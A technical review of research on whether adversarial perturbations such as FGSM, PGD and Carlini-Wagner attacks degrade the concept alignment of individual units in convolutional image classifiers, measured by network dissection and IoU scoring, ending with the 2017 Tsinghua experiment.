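# Does adversarial perturbation degrade the concept alignment of individual neurons in convolutional networks?

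## Units, concepts and adversarial images

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognizes images by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new maps from those of the layer before, and the last one gives a probability for every class the network can recognize. Training on labeled images determines what each layer computes. In the 2010s, researchers found that some individual components in the later layers respond mostly to one thing people have a word for, such as a dog or a lamp. They also found that a tiny, carefully computed change to an image, which a person doesn't notice, can make a network misclassify it. These findings raise the question of whether a component that responds to beds in ordinary photographs still responds to them after the photographs are altered in this way. Most of the relevant research dates from 2017 to 2024 and concerns AlexNet,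 VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, four families of image classifier from 2012 to 2016.

### What a unit computes

This report examines individual units, which many papers call neurons or channels. Each unit in a convolutional layer has one small set of weights, its filter. At every position, the network multiplies these same weights by the values in a small patch of the previous layer's maps, adds the products and, in the networks discussed here, replaces a negative sum with zero. For each image, this produces a grid of numbers, the unit's activation map, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 values, and that of AlexNet has 256, each with a map of 13 by 13.

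*Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) gives an example from a VGG-16 network that classifies photographs of places. In a picture of a baseball field, unit 208 in the last convolutional layer activates strongly on the upper bodies of two players. Across many pictures, the unit responds strongly to people in hats, regardless of the hat or the pose, and weakly to people without hats.

The name "object detector" for such units comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). The researchers trained an AlexNet-style network on 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene, with no labels for the objects in them. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it most. To find which part of each image mattered, they covered a small square at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how much the activation changed. They then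 showed paid annotators the top 60 segments for each unit and asked them to name a common theme and mark the segments that did not fit it. In every layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their segments. The themes were mostly colors and simple shapes in the early layers, and often whole objects in the deepest ones. This makes sense if scenes consist of objects. When the researchers deleted as much of a bedroom picture as they could without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases.

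Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and in the same paper they questioned whether individual units align with concepts. They compared the images that most excite a single unit with those that most excite a random weighted mixture of all the units in a layer, and found that both sets look equally coherent to a person. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

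### Network dissection

Asking people to name units is slow, and it covers only the images at the very top of a unit's range. In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, replaced the annotators with a calculation. They treat every unit as if its job were to mark the pixels that belong to some concept, and measure how well it does that job for each concept on a long list. The procedure needs no further training of the network:

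1. Run every image of a labeled collection through the network and store the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$ for each image $x$.
2. Pool all the values that unit $k$ takes, over all positions in all images, and set a threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image by interpolation, since a grid of 13 by 13 is far coarser than the labels.
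4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$, the region where it "fires".
5. Compare that mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, which marks the pixels that people have labeled with the concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the value exceeds 0.04.

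The score in the fifth step is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that carry at least one label of the same category as $c$, so that a collection with labels for textures only does not count against a unit that responds to birds.

Suppose there are three images. In the first, a bird covers 800 pixels and the unit fires on 300, of which 200 lie on the bird. In the second, there is no bird, but the unit fires on 100 pixels. In the third, a bird covers 600 pixels and the unit does not fire. The intersections add up to 200 pixels and the unions to 900 + 100 + 600 = 1,600, which gives an IoU of 0.125. The unit counts as a bird detector by a wide margin, although it does not fire on one of the two birds.

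*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the IoU cut-off of 0.04 is very low, that its inventors give no reason for it, and that even their best units reach only about 0.3. The project page of Bau and colleagues supports the last point. The highest-scoring of its selected examples, a train unit in a ResNet, reaches 0.293, and most score between 0.07 and 0.2. These scores are low partly because a unit fires on only about 0.5% of all pixels, too few to cover a large object. If a concept takes up 5% of the pixels, a unit that fires only on that concept still scores at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, unless it fires more often than average on the images that enter the sum. A low IoU can therefore result from firing in the wrong place, firing on too little of the right place, or both. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off on the ground that other values change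 the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That is adequate for comparing networks, but less so for judging whether a particular unit, with a score of 0.045 say, has lost its concept.

Two checks support the method. In the first, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 image patches per unit from an AlexNet trained on places and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a recognizable theme, and for these the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The second check tested the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. If that were true, replacing the last layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them (strictly, a rotation, which loses no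 information) should leave the number of concepts with a detector about the same, but the number fell by 80%. Single units therefore have some concept alignment that adversarial perturbation could degrade, as the question about adversarial images presupposes.

Whether "detector" is the right word remains open. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) questions the term for units that dissection had labeled. The 2023 critique adds that a high score does not reveal what the network uses a unit for, and that finding out would require removing the unit.

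### Broden and its successor

The original method uses a labeled image collection called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections and merged their labels so that each corresponds to an English word. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), it has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Example |
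|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | swirly |
| Color | 11 | 59,250 | pink |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words occur in more than one category. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program assigned the color labels. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labeled cat, leg and black.

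Dissection can find only the concepts labeled in Broden. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that a unit that responds to a concept missing from the list scores poorly, however well people would understand it. The concepts found in a layer also depend on its depth. Of the 57 units with a recognizable theme in the first layer of their AlexNet, 36 responded to colors and 19 to textures, while 114 of the 194 in the last convolutional layer responded to objects. The labels can also be wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes inspecting a version of Broden repackaged as image crops after getting inconsistent results, and discarding 27 of its 170 concepts as wrongly annotated. It is unclear how many of these errors were in the original dataset, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on a single label for a single unit.

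*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of the method that doesn't need human masks for the images it scores. It generates the masks with the segmentation model from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), which labels the pixels of any photograph with objects, parts and materials. This version also raises the share of positions on which a unit fires from 0.5% to 1%, and extends the list to 1,825 concepts, partly by dividing objects into top, bottom, left and right halves. The formula is the same apart from notation, and the cut-off is unchanged.

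With a segmentation model as the reference, one can score units on any images, including the kind the network is tested on. But the model makes many errors, with a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects against human labels. It is also a neural network, which complicates its use on adversarial images. A unit with a modest score can still be quite good at detecting an object that it outlines poorly. Scored this way, unit 150 of a VGG-16 scene classifier has an IoU of 0.09 with airplanes, yet a simple threshold on its peak activation tells airplane pictures from others in a separate collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

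### How an attack finds its perturbation

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust a network's weights and lower its error, while the images stay fixed. An adversarial attack uses the gradient to change the image instead, while the weights stay fixed. The loss $J(x, y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to class $y$ for image $x$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ shows whether raising each color value of each pixel would increase or decrease the loss.

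Szegedy and colleagues used a slow general-purpose optimizer to find the perturbations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\mathrm{true}}))$$

so that every value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss for the true class. They explain its success by addition. Take a component that forms a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. Moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n$ = 150,528 values. Many invisible changes make one large one. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel.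 Nothing in this argument is peculiar to the output of a network, and in principle the same trick could push a unit in the middle.

The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ limits how much these attacks can change any single pixel value (the $L_\infty$ norm of the perturbation), but not how many pixels they can change. Papers give it either on the 0 to 255 scale used to store colors or as a fraction of that range, so 8 and 8/255 (about 0.03) mean the same. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept $\varepsilon$ at 16 or below in most of their experiments, because people perceive such a change as slight noise, if at all.

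They also turned the single step into many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) moves each value by 1, recomputes the gradient, and clips any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, uses essentially the same update:

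$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ are the weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point within that set. With a bound of 8, a pixel value of 120 can vary between 112 and 128. Mądry and colleagues started the search at random points inside the allowed region instead of at the clean image. They used 100,000 such starts per image, on small images of digits and objects, and the search ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that an attacker with access to gradients will not find much better perturbations.

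All these formulas describe untargeted attacks, which push the image away from its true class toward any other class. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong class chosen in advance, which reverses the sign of the step. The distinction matters more for units than for accuracy. ImageNet, the usual dataset for training object classifiers, has 1,000 classes, and Kurakin and colleagues remark that an untargeted attack on it may merely turn one breed of sled dog into another. That change would not require a unit that responds to dogs to respond differently. They therefore proposed the iterative least-likely class method, which targets the class that the network considers least probable for the image, such as an airplane for a picture of a dog. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that networks misclassify more than 99% of the resulting images, while FGSM causes errors on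 63% to 69% of ImageNet pictures for bounds from 2 to 32.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, works differently. PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and does as much damage as it can within it. Carlini and Wagner fix the damage, a chosen target class $t$, and look for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that achieves it. In the most common version, they minimize

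$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term is the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. In the second, $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before conversion to probabilities, so $f$ is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target. A search over the constant $c$ finds the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. The setting $\kappa$ determines the margin by which the target's score must exceed all others. With $\kappa = 0$, the usual value in the paper, the attack gains nothing from raising the target's score above that of the next-highest class. An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary would probably disturb the inner layers less than one on which PGD has used its whole perturbation budget, so results from the two kinds of attack are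 not directly comparable.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defense is to train on the attacks. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

that is, the weights with the lowest average loss when every image comes with the worst perturbation the bound allows. In practice each training step has two parts. The program first runs PGD against the current network to turn a batch of images into adversarial ones, and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies those images correctly. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the adjusted network. Resistance gained in this way is real but partial. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest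 attack they tried. Goodfellow and colleagues, who had used a simpler version with FGSM, noticed something else in a network for handwritten digits: after adversarial training its filters looked more localized and easier to interpret. An adversarially trained network is thus a different network with different units, and what dissection finds in it on clean images is a separate matter from what an attack does to the units of an ordinary one.

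### The question

An attack succeeds if the network's final output is wrong, whatever happens in the intermediate layers. For example, an attack might make the network classify a photograph of a bird as a bed. The bird units might still fire on the bird, with the error arising only when later layers combine their output with that of hundreds of other units. Or the bird units might stop firing while bed units start firing on an empty patch of sky. Many intermediate cases are possible, and the effect may differ between early and late layers.

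Dissection makes the question precise. Let unit $k$ be a detector for concept $c$ on clean images, and let $x+\delta$ be an adversarial version of image $x$. A person sees the same things in both images, so $L_c(x)$ is still the correct mask for $x+\delta$. The question is whether the region where the unit fires on $x+\delta$ matches that mask as well as the region where it fires on $x$. The answer can depend on scoring details, such as whether the threshold $T_k$ comes from clean or adversarial images.

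## How a unit is scored on attacked images

Running dissection on adversarial images involves five choices: where the threshold comes from, what kind of change to record, which class to score against, which attack to use, and which control to compare it with. Some of these choices can change the measured loss of concept alignment from large to small, even when the activations are the same.

### Where the threshold comes from

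In a hypothetical set of clean images with 100,000 pixels in total, a unit fires on the top 0.5%, which is 500 pixels, and its concept covers 1,000. The two regions share 300 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,200 = 0.25. An attack then shrinks all the unit's activations. If the researcher keeps the threshold from the clean images, the unit fires on only 60 pixels, 40 of which lie on the concept. The IoU is 40/1,020 = 0.039, just under the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit no longer counts as a detector. If the researcher recomputes the threshold on the attacked images, the unit fires on 500 pixels by definition. If 200 of them lie on the concept, the IoU is 200/1,300 = 0.154, almost four times the cut-off.

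| Images and threshold | Firing pixels | Overlap | IoU | Share of firing pixels on the concept | Share of the concept on which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500 | 300 | 0.25 | 60% | 30% |
| Attacked, clean threshold | 60 | 40 | 0.039 | 67% | 4% |
| Attacked, recomputed threshold | 500 | 200 | 0.154 | 40% | 20% |

The last two columns help to explain the result. With the clean threshold, the unit seems to have lost its concept because its response is weaker, but two thirds of the pixels where it still fires lie on the concept, slightly more than before the attack. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) lists such percentages alongside IoU. It also scores units over several ranges of activation instead of only the highest values, which would show whether a weakened response to birds had merely moved into a lower range.

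An attack can also make a unit fire on too many pixels. If 2,000 pixels reached the clean threshold and 400 of them lay on the concept, the IoU would be 400/2,600, which is again 0.154. The unit would cover more of the concept than it did on clean images, but it would fire on 1,600 pixels where the concept is absent.

One reason to use the clean threshold is that the weights of later layers do not change during an attack, so a unit whose activations shrink to a tenth contributes a tenth as much to the sums those layers compute. However, the threshold is only a convention for drawing a mask, which is a reason to recompute it. If an attack halved every activation of a unit, the recomputed threshold would also halve and the IoU would stay the same, whereas the clean threshold could make the unit appear to have lost its concept even though its maps had kept their shape. Reporting both results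 separates a unit whose activations have weakened from one that fires in the wrong places.

Recomputing the threshold fails in the extreme case where an attack silences a unit at more than 99.5% of positions, because the threshold then drops to zero and every pixel counts as firing. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) take an intermediate approach in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, computing the threshold on a probing set in which they have altered fewer than 10% of the images.

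The share of positions on which a unit may fire also matters. While the two versions of dissection by Bau and colleagues use 0.5% and 1%, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, give 5%, possibly a slip for 0.5%, since they otherwise follow the 2017 method. With 5%, the unit in the example would fire on 5,000 pixels, and its IoU with a concept of 1,000 pixels could not exceed 0.2. For large concepts the problem is the reverse. A unit that fires at random on a fraction $q$ of the pixels has an expected overlap of $pq$ with a concept that covers a fraction $p$, and so an IoU of roughly

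$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

For a concept that covers a fifth of all pixels, as walls or sky might, the IoU expected by chance is 0.005 when $q$ is 0.5% and 0.042 when $q$ is 5%. At 5%, a unit with no concept alignment could pass the cut-off of 0.04, so detector counts based on different quantiles are not comparable.

### Counting detectors, checking labels or tracking regions

The simplest measure is the number of units that are still detectors after the attack. It can miss even a complete change. Suppose a layer has three units, with the following best labels and IoU values:

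| Unit | On clean images | On attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird (0.12) | bed (0.06) |
| 2 | bed (0.09) | car (0.05) |
| 3 | car (0.07) | bird (0.08) |

There are three detectors both before and after the attack, and they detect the same concepts, but no unit has kept its label. Bau and colleagues usually report the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, which is even less sensitive to changes in individual units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that as many as 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", so an attack could stop 36 of them from matching it without changing the number of detected concepts.

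Checking whether each unit keeps its own label avoids this problem but can exaggerate small changes. A unit can exceed the cut-off for several concepts, and dissection keeps only the one with the highest score. If a unit scores 0.081 for dogs and 0.080 for cats, a loss of 0.002 on dogs is enough to change its label. The most direct measure keeps the clean label fixed and compares the unit's IoU for that concept before and after the attack. This measure is also biased, because the label scored highest among more than a thousand candidates on the clean images, probably partly by luck, and some of that luck may disappear when the images change in any way. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend using separate images for choosing a label and for evaluating it. For attacks, this would mean labeling the units on one half of the probing images, then scoring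 them on clean and attacked versions of the other half.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study how much a label depends on the particular probing images. They show that with probability $1-\delta$, the measured IoU of a unit with a given concept differs from its true value by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

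where $n$ is the number of samples on which the unit fires, the concept is present, or both. The size of the whole probing set does not matter. If $n$ is 500 images and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is 0.06, which is larger than the usual cut-off. Actual errors are generally smaller, because this is a worst-case bound. Network dissection also counts pixels rather than whole images, and using the same photographs before and after the attack cancels part of the sampling error. Still, rare concepts give unreliable labels even without an attack.

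To measure the uncertainty in a unit's label, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws many new probing sets at random from the original one. They collect the labels that the unit receives across these draws into a set that should contain the true concept with a chosen probability. If a unit's label changes on attacked images but the new label already belongs to its set for clean images, the change is weak evidence that the attack had any effect.

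The remaining option, used by Xu and colleagues, is to measure how far the firing region moves by comparing the mask of each clean image with that of its adversarial version. This needs no labels, but it doesn't measure concept alignment. If a unit fires on 300 pixels of a bird's head and, after the attack, on 300 pixels of its tail, the masks differ at 600 pixels while the IoU with "bird" is unchanged.

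### The original class and the target class

When an attack makes a network classify a photograph of a bird as a bed, a unit can be scored against the original class (bird) or the target class (bed). The first score shows whether bird units still respond to the bird, and the second shows whether bed units respond to a picture without a bed. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) computes both scores.

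IoU on an attacked image should be scored against the original content, because a photograph without a bed has no region where a bed unit should fire, even after the attack. Firing on such images still lowers the unit's IoU by enlarging the union. Suppose a bed unit has an overlap of 300 pixels and a union of 1,200, and after the attack it responds to real beds exactly as before but also fires on 900 pixels in pictures of birds. Its IoU falls from 0.25 to 300/2,100 = 0.143. A drop in IoU therefore doesn't prove that a unit has stopped recognizing its concept. Calculating the score separately for images with and without the concept distinguishes a loss of recognition from false firing.

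The reference masks should come from the clean images, even when a segmentation network produces them. If that network ran on the adversarial images, the perturbation could change its output too. A drop in IoU might then result from errors in the masks, and if both networks made the same mistake, a unit could seem to have kept its concept when it had not.

### The attack, its strength and its target

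Since most attacks aim at the classifier's output, their effect on any one unit is a by-product. This follows from the chain rule, by which the gradient of the loss is a sum over all the units of a layer:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial A_k}$$

The first factor describes how the pixels influence unit $k$, and the second describes how unit $k$ influences the loss. If the second is close to zero, changing that unit barely helps the attack, even if a perturbation could easily change it. The units that matter to the loss are all affected by the same perturbation, along with hundreds of others, and the perturbation that would change one of them most may not work well for the rest.

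One can instead aim the perturbation at a single unit. Srivastava and colleagues do this by minimizing

$$a_{k,c}(x+\delta) - a_{k,t}(x+\delta)$$

within a bound on the size of $\delta$. Here $a_{k,c}$ is the average activation of unit $k$ on the pixels labeled with its current concept $c$, and $a_{k,t}$ is its average on the pixels of another concept $t$. To relabel a bus unit as a bed unit, the attack lowers its activation on buses and raises it on beds. The classifier's prediction does not appear in the formula.

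An attack on a unit shows how far that unit's concept alignment can be degraded, while an attack on the output shows how the unit's alignment changes when the network misclassifies an image. A unit could fail badly under the first attack and barely change under the second. An attack on a unit need not change the predicted class. Srivastava and colleagues report that relabeling one unit lowered the network's accuracy by less than 2%, but this is weaker evidence of unchanged predictions than it seems. They altered only 800 of the 36,500 images in their example, so misclassifying every altered image would have lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

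Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose attacks that control both the predicted class and the concepts a network detects. They add outputs to a trained network that indicate whether an inner layer has detected concepts such as "red" or "octagonal", then search for perturbations that break a rule such as "whatever is red and octagonal is a stop sign". A successful attack on this rule makes the network miss the stop sign while still detecting both concepts. An attack on a different rule could make it miss the octagon while still detecting the stop sign. This short position paper has no experimental results, and its concept outputs combine many units, but the same approach would suit single units well. If an attack could make the network classify a bird as a bed without changing the activations of its bird units, misclassification would not require those units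 to lose their concept.

Even with a single attack method, the result depends on the attack's strength and target. A weak attack may leave many predictions unchanged, in which case the average over all images mixes successful attacks with failed ones. Testing several strengths and reporting how often each succeeds is more informative. An attack that changes the prediction from one dog breed to another is unlikely to change dog units much.

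Most images in Broden have no label among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because they come from collections made for segmentation and texture recognition. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet network must therefore push the image away from the network's prediction on the clean version, which may be arbitrary for an image such as a close-up of a fabric. Attacks that target the least likely class don't need a true label, but they still start from an image the network may not have classified sensibly.

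### Random noise of equal size

If a unit's IoU falls under attack, the cause could be the direction of the perturbation or just the change in pixels. Random noise alone can change the concept assigned to some units, so a comparison with random noise is needed to tell how much of the loss is specifically adversarial.

The noise must be as large as the perturbation, and this depends on how one measures size. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ obeys the same bound as an FGSM perturbation, but its typical size (the root mean square) is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, about 58% as large. Such a control would overstate how much the attack differs from random noise. Moving each value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random matches FGSM on both measures, and is at least as large as any perturbation PGD can find within the same bound. Srivastava and colleagues use two-valued noise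 of this general type, with the noise level and the attack's bound both set to 6/255.

Even a well-matched noise control cannot show whether damage to a unit contributed to the wrong prediction. Noise of this size usually leaves the predicted class unchanged, whereas a successful attack changes it. If the attack damages a unit more than the noise does, the direction of the perturbation matters, but the damage may still be a side effect.

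### Is IoU the right score?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring how well a concept describes a unit. They required the score to fall when a correct description was spoiled. In one test they deleted half of the concept's labels at random, and in another they added false labels until there were twice as many labels. Only five scores passed both tests, including IoU, which fell for 94% of units in the first test and almost 100% in the second.

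The share of a unit's most strongly activating images that contain the concept, a popular measure since the first work on object detectors, failed the second test completely. The paper's example is a unit that responds to dogs and cats. All the images that activate it contain animals, so "animal" gets a perfect score even if the unit ignores bears and monkeys. Similarly, if a bird unit on attacked images still had birds among its top images but had stopped responding to most other birds, this measure would not reflect the loss.

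Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose function they knew, such as those in the final layer, where each unit stands for one class. Correlation between activation and concept was best at picking out the right descriptions, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.81 for IoU. They suspect that turning activations into a yes-or-no mask discards useful information, and that no single threshold suits all units. Correlation needs no threshold, but it still does not detect fading. Dividing all of a unit's activations by ten changes neither its correlation with the concept nor, if the threshold is recomputed, its IoU. A study that used correlation would have to report the average response strength separately.

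Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show why it also matters where in the image a response occurs. They trained probes, small classifiers that recognize a concept from the activations of a whole layer, on a ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each object they trained an ordinary probe, then a second probe whose positive examples were images without the object that the first had wrongly classified as containing it. The second probe still recognized the object in new images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. Much of what the probes had learned was evidently context, such as roads for cars.

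They propose three kinds of measure to detect this:

- **Hard accuracy** is the accuracy after replacing the background with that of a random image without the concept. For ordinary probes it was 55%, down from 83% on unaltered images.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the evidence for a concept that comes from pixels where the concept is present. Ordinary probes scored 16%, and probes trained with masks scored 23%.
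- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the probe's output changes when one flips the image, removes its color, adds Gaussian noise or replaces the background.

Image-level tests of single units can be misleading. The VGG-16 unit that tells airplane pictures from others might do so partly by responding to sky or runways, and an attack could disturb that response instead of its response to airplanes. IoU reduces this problem somewhat because it penalizes firing outside the object.

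Augmentation robustness seems the most relevant measure for attacks, but it is the hardest to apply to a single unit. It divides the change along the probe's direction by the change in the whole layer, and subtracts the average result from 1. The layer tested has about 100,000 activation values. In a space that large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change and would score above 0.99, so the reported values of 0.96 to 0.99 for noise are less impressive than they look. For a single unit, the score would depend only on the unit's share of the layer's total change. An attack that disrupted every unit equally would therefore leave each with a high score, even if none still responded to its concept.

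## The 2017 Tsinghua experiment on the images that excite a unit most

In 2017 Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether a network's units still match the objects in an image when an attack makes the network misclassify it. They concluded that the units stop matching the objects, and that units earlier researchers had called object detectors had never really detected objects.

### Half a million adversarial images

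The experiment used the validation set of ImageNet, which has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. The researchers made ten adversarial versions of every photograph, one for each of the ten classes that the networks considered least likely, for a total of 500,000 images. Each version was meant to mislead AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at the same time. For a photograph $x$ and a target class $y^*$, the attack looks for the image $x^*$ that minimizes

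$$\lambda \, d(x, x^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell\left(y^*, f^{(i)}(x^*)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, $\ell$ is the loss of network $f^{(i)}$ for the target class, and the constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly large changes to the image are penalized.

The method comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They found that at most 4% of targeted adversarial images made for one network made a second network predict the intended class. When they made images for four networks at once, 11% to 46% succeeded on a fifth. Dong and colleagues chose the method because an image that misleads three networks in the same way is less likely to exploit a quirk of one of them.

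The three networks classified between 0.02% and 0.32% of the adversarial images correctly, so the attack almost always caused an error. The paper gives only the accuracy, so it is less clear what share of the images the networks assigned to the target class. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, that share was between 63% and 99% for the networks that the attack had used.

### The favorite images of a unit

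For each unit, Dong and colleagues ranked all images by how strongly they activated it and kept the top 1% of each set (500 clean images and 5,000 adversarial ones). They highlighted the part of each image that mattered for the activation, using the covering method that Zhou and colleagues used in 2014 to find object detectors.

Unit 147 in the last convolutional block of VGG-16 is the researchers' main example. The clean images that excite it most show the heads of birds. The adversarial images that excite it most show objects with nothing obvious in common, but the network misclassifies most of them as birds. Adversarial images that do contain birds activate the unit less. The researchers found the same pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-18. Units seemed to respond to the class that the network was about to predict, whatever the picture showed.

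To test this beyond a few examples, the researchers computed class distributions for the clean and adversarial images that excite each unit most. For the clean images, $p$ is the share of each class. Each adversarial image has both an original class and a target class, so $q$ gives the shares by original class and $\tilde{q}$ gives them by target class. The researchers compared these distributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no class in common. $\mathrm{CS}_1$ compares $p$ with $q$, and $\mathrm{CS}_2$ compares $p$ with $\tilde{q}$.

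In a simplified case with only two classes, birds and vans, suppose that 80% of a unit's favorite clean images show birds, so $p = (0.8, 0.2)$. Among its favorite adversarial images, 10% show birds, but 90% are aimed at the class "bird", so $q = (0.1, 0.9)$ and $\tilde{q} = (0.9, 0.1)$. Then

$$\mathrm{CS}_1 = \frac{0.8 \cdot 0.1 + 0.2 \cdot 0.9}{\sqrt{0.8^2+0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.1^2+0.9^2}} \approx 0.35, \qquad \mathrm{CS}_2 = \frac{0.8 \cdot 0.9 + 0.2 \cdot 0.1}{\sqrt{0.8^2+0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.9^2+0.1^2}} \approx 0.99$$

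A low $\mathrm{CS}_1$ with a high $\mathrm{CS}_2$ means that the images that excite the unit most have changed in content but still belong to the same classes under the labels the attacker assigned.

The actual scores also give partial credit for related classes. ImageNet distinguishes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a unit that moves from one breed to another has changed less than one that moves from dogs to vans. The researchers measured relatedness with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. If $d$ is the number of steps between two classes in the tree, their similarity is

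$$c_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2(w_i, w_j)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma = 1$. The credit falls off quickly. Two kinds of domestic cat are two steps apart and have a similarity of 0.14, while a Persian cat and a wolfhound, four steps apart, have 0.0003. In the example above, replacing birds and vans with two kinds of cat would raise $\mathrm{CS}_1$ from 0.35 to 0.46. Only very close relatives make a difference.

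### More meaningful units seem to change more

Color and texture units respond to images of many classes, whereas a unit for bird heads responds to a few related ones. Dong and colleagues used this difference to rank units by how meaningful they are. Their "level and consistency" score is

$$\mathrm{LC} = p^{\top} C\, p = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, c_{ij} \, p_j$$

where $C$ contains the similarities between all pairs of classes. The score is high when a unit's favorite clean images come from few classes or from closely related ones. Since the validation set has only 50 images per class, no class can make up more than a tenth of a list of 500. A unit whose favorites come evenly from ten unrelated classes therefore scores 0.1, and one whose favorites come from ten classes two steps apart scores 0.22, about the highest value possible. The paper gives one bird unit a score of 0.17 and a unit for yellow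 things 0.05.

To check the score, five volunteers each compared 2,000 pairs of VGG-16 units. They looked at the nine images that excited each unit most and decided which unit in the pair more consistently represented a higher-level concept. Their choices agreed with the score in 84% to 89% of cases. However, the score measures a unit's preference for classes rather than for concepts. A unit that reliably detected wheels would score low because wheels occur in pictures of many things, such as cars, bicycles and tractors.

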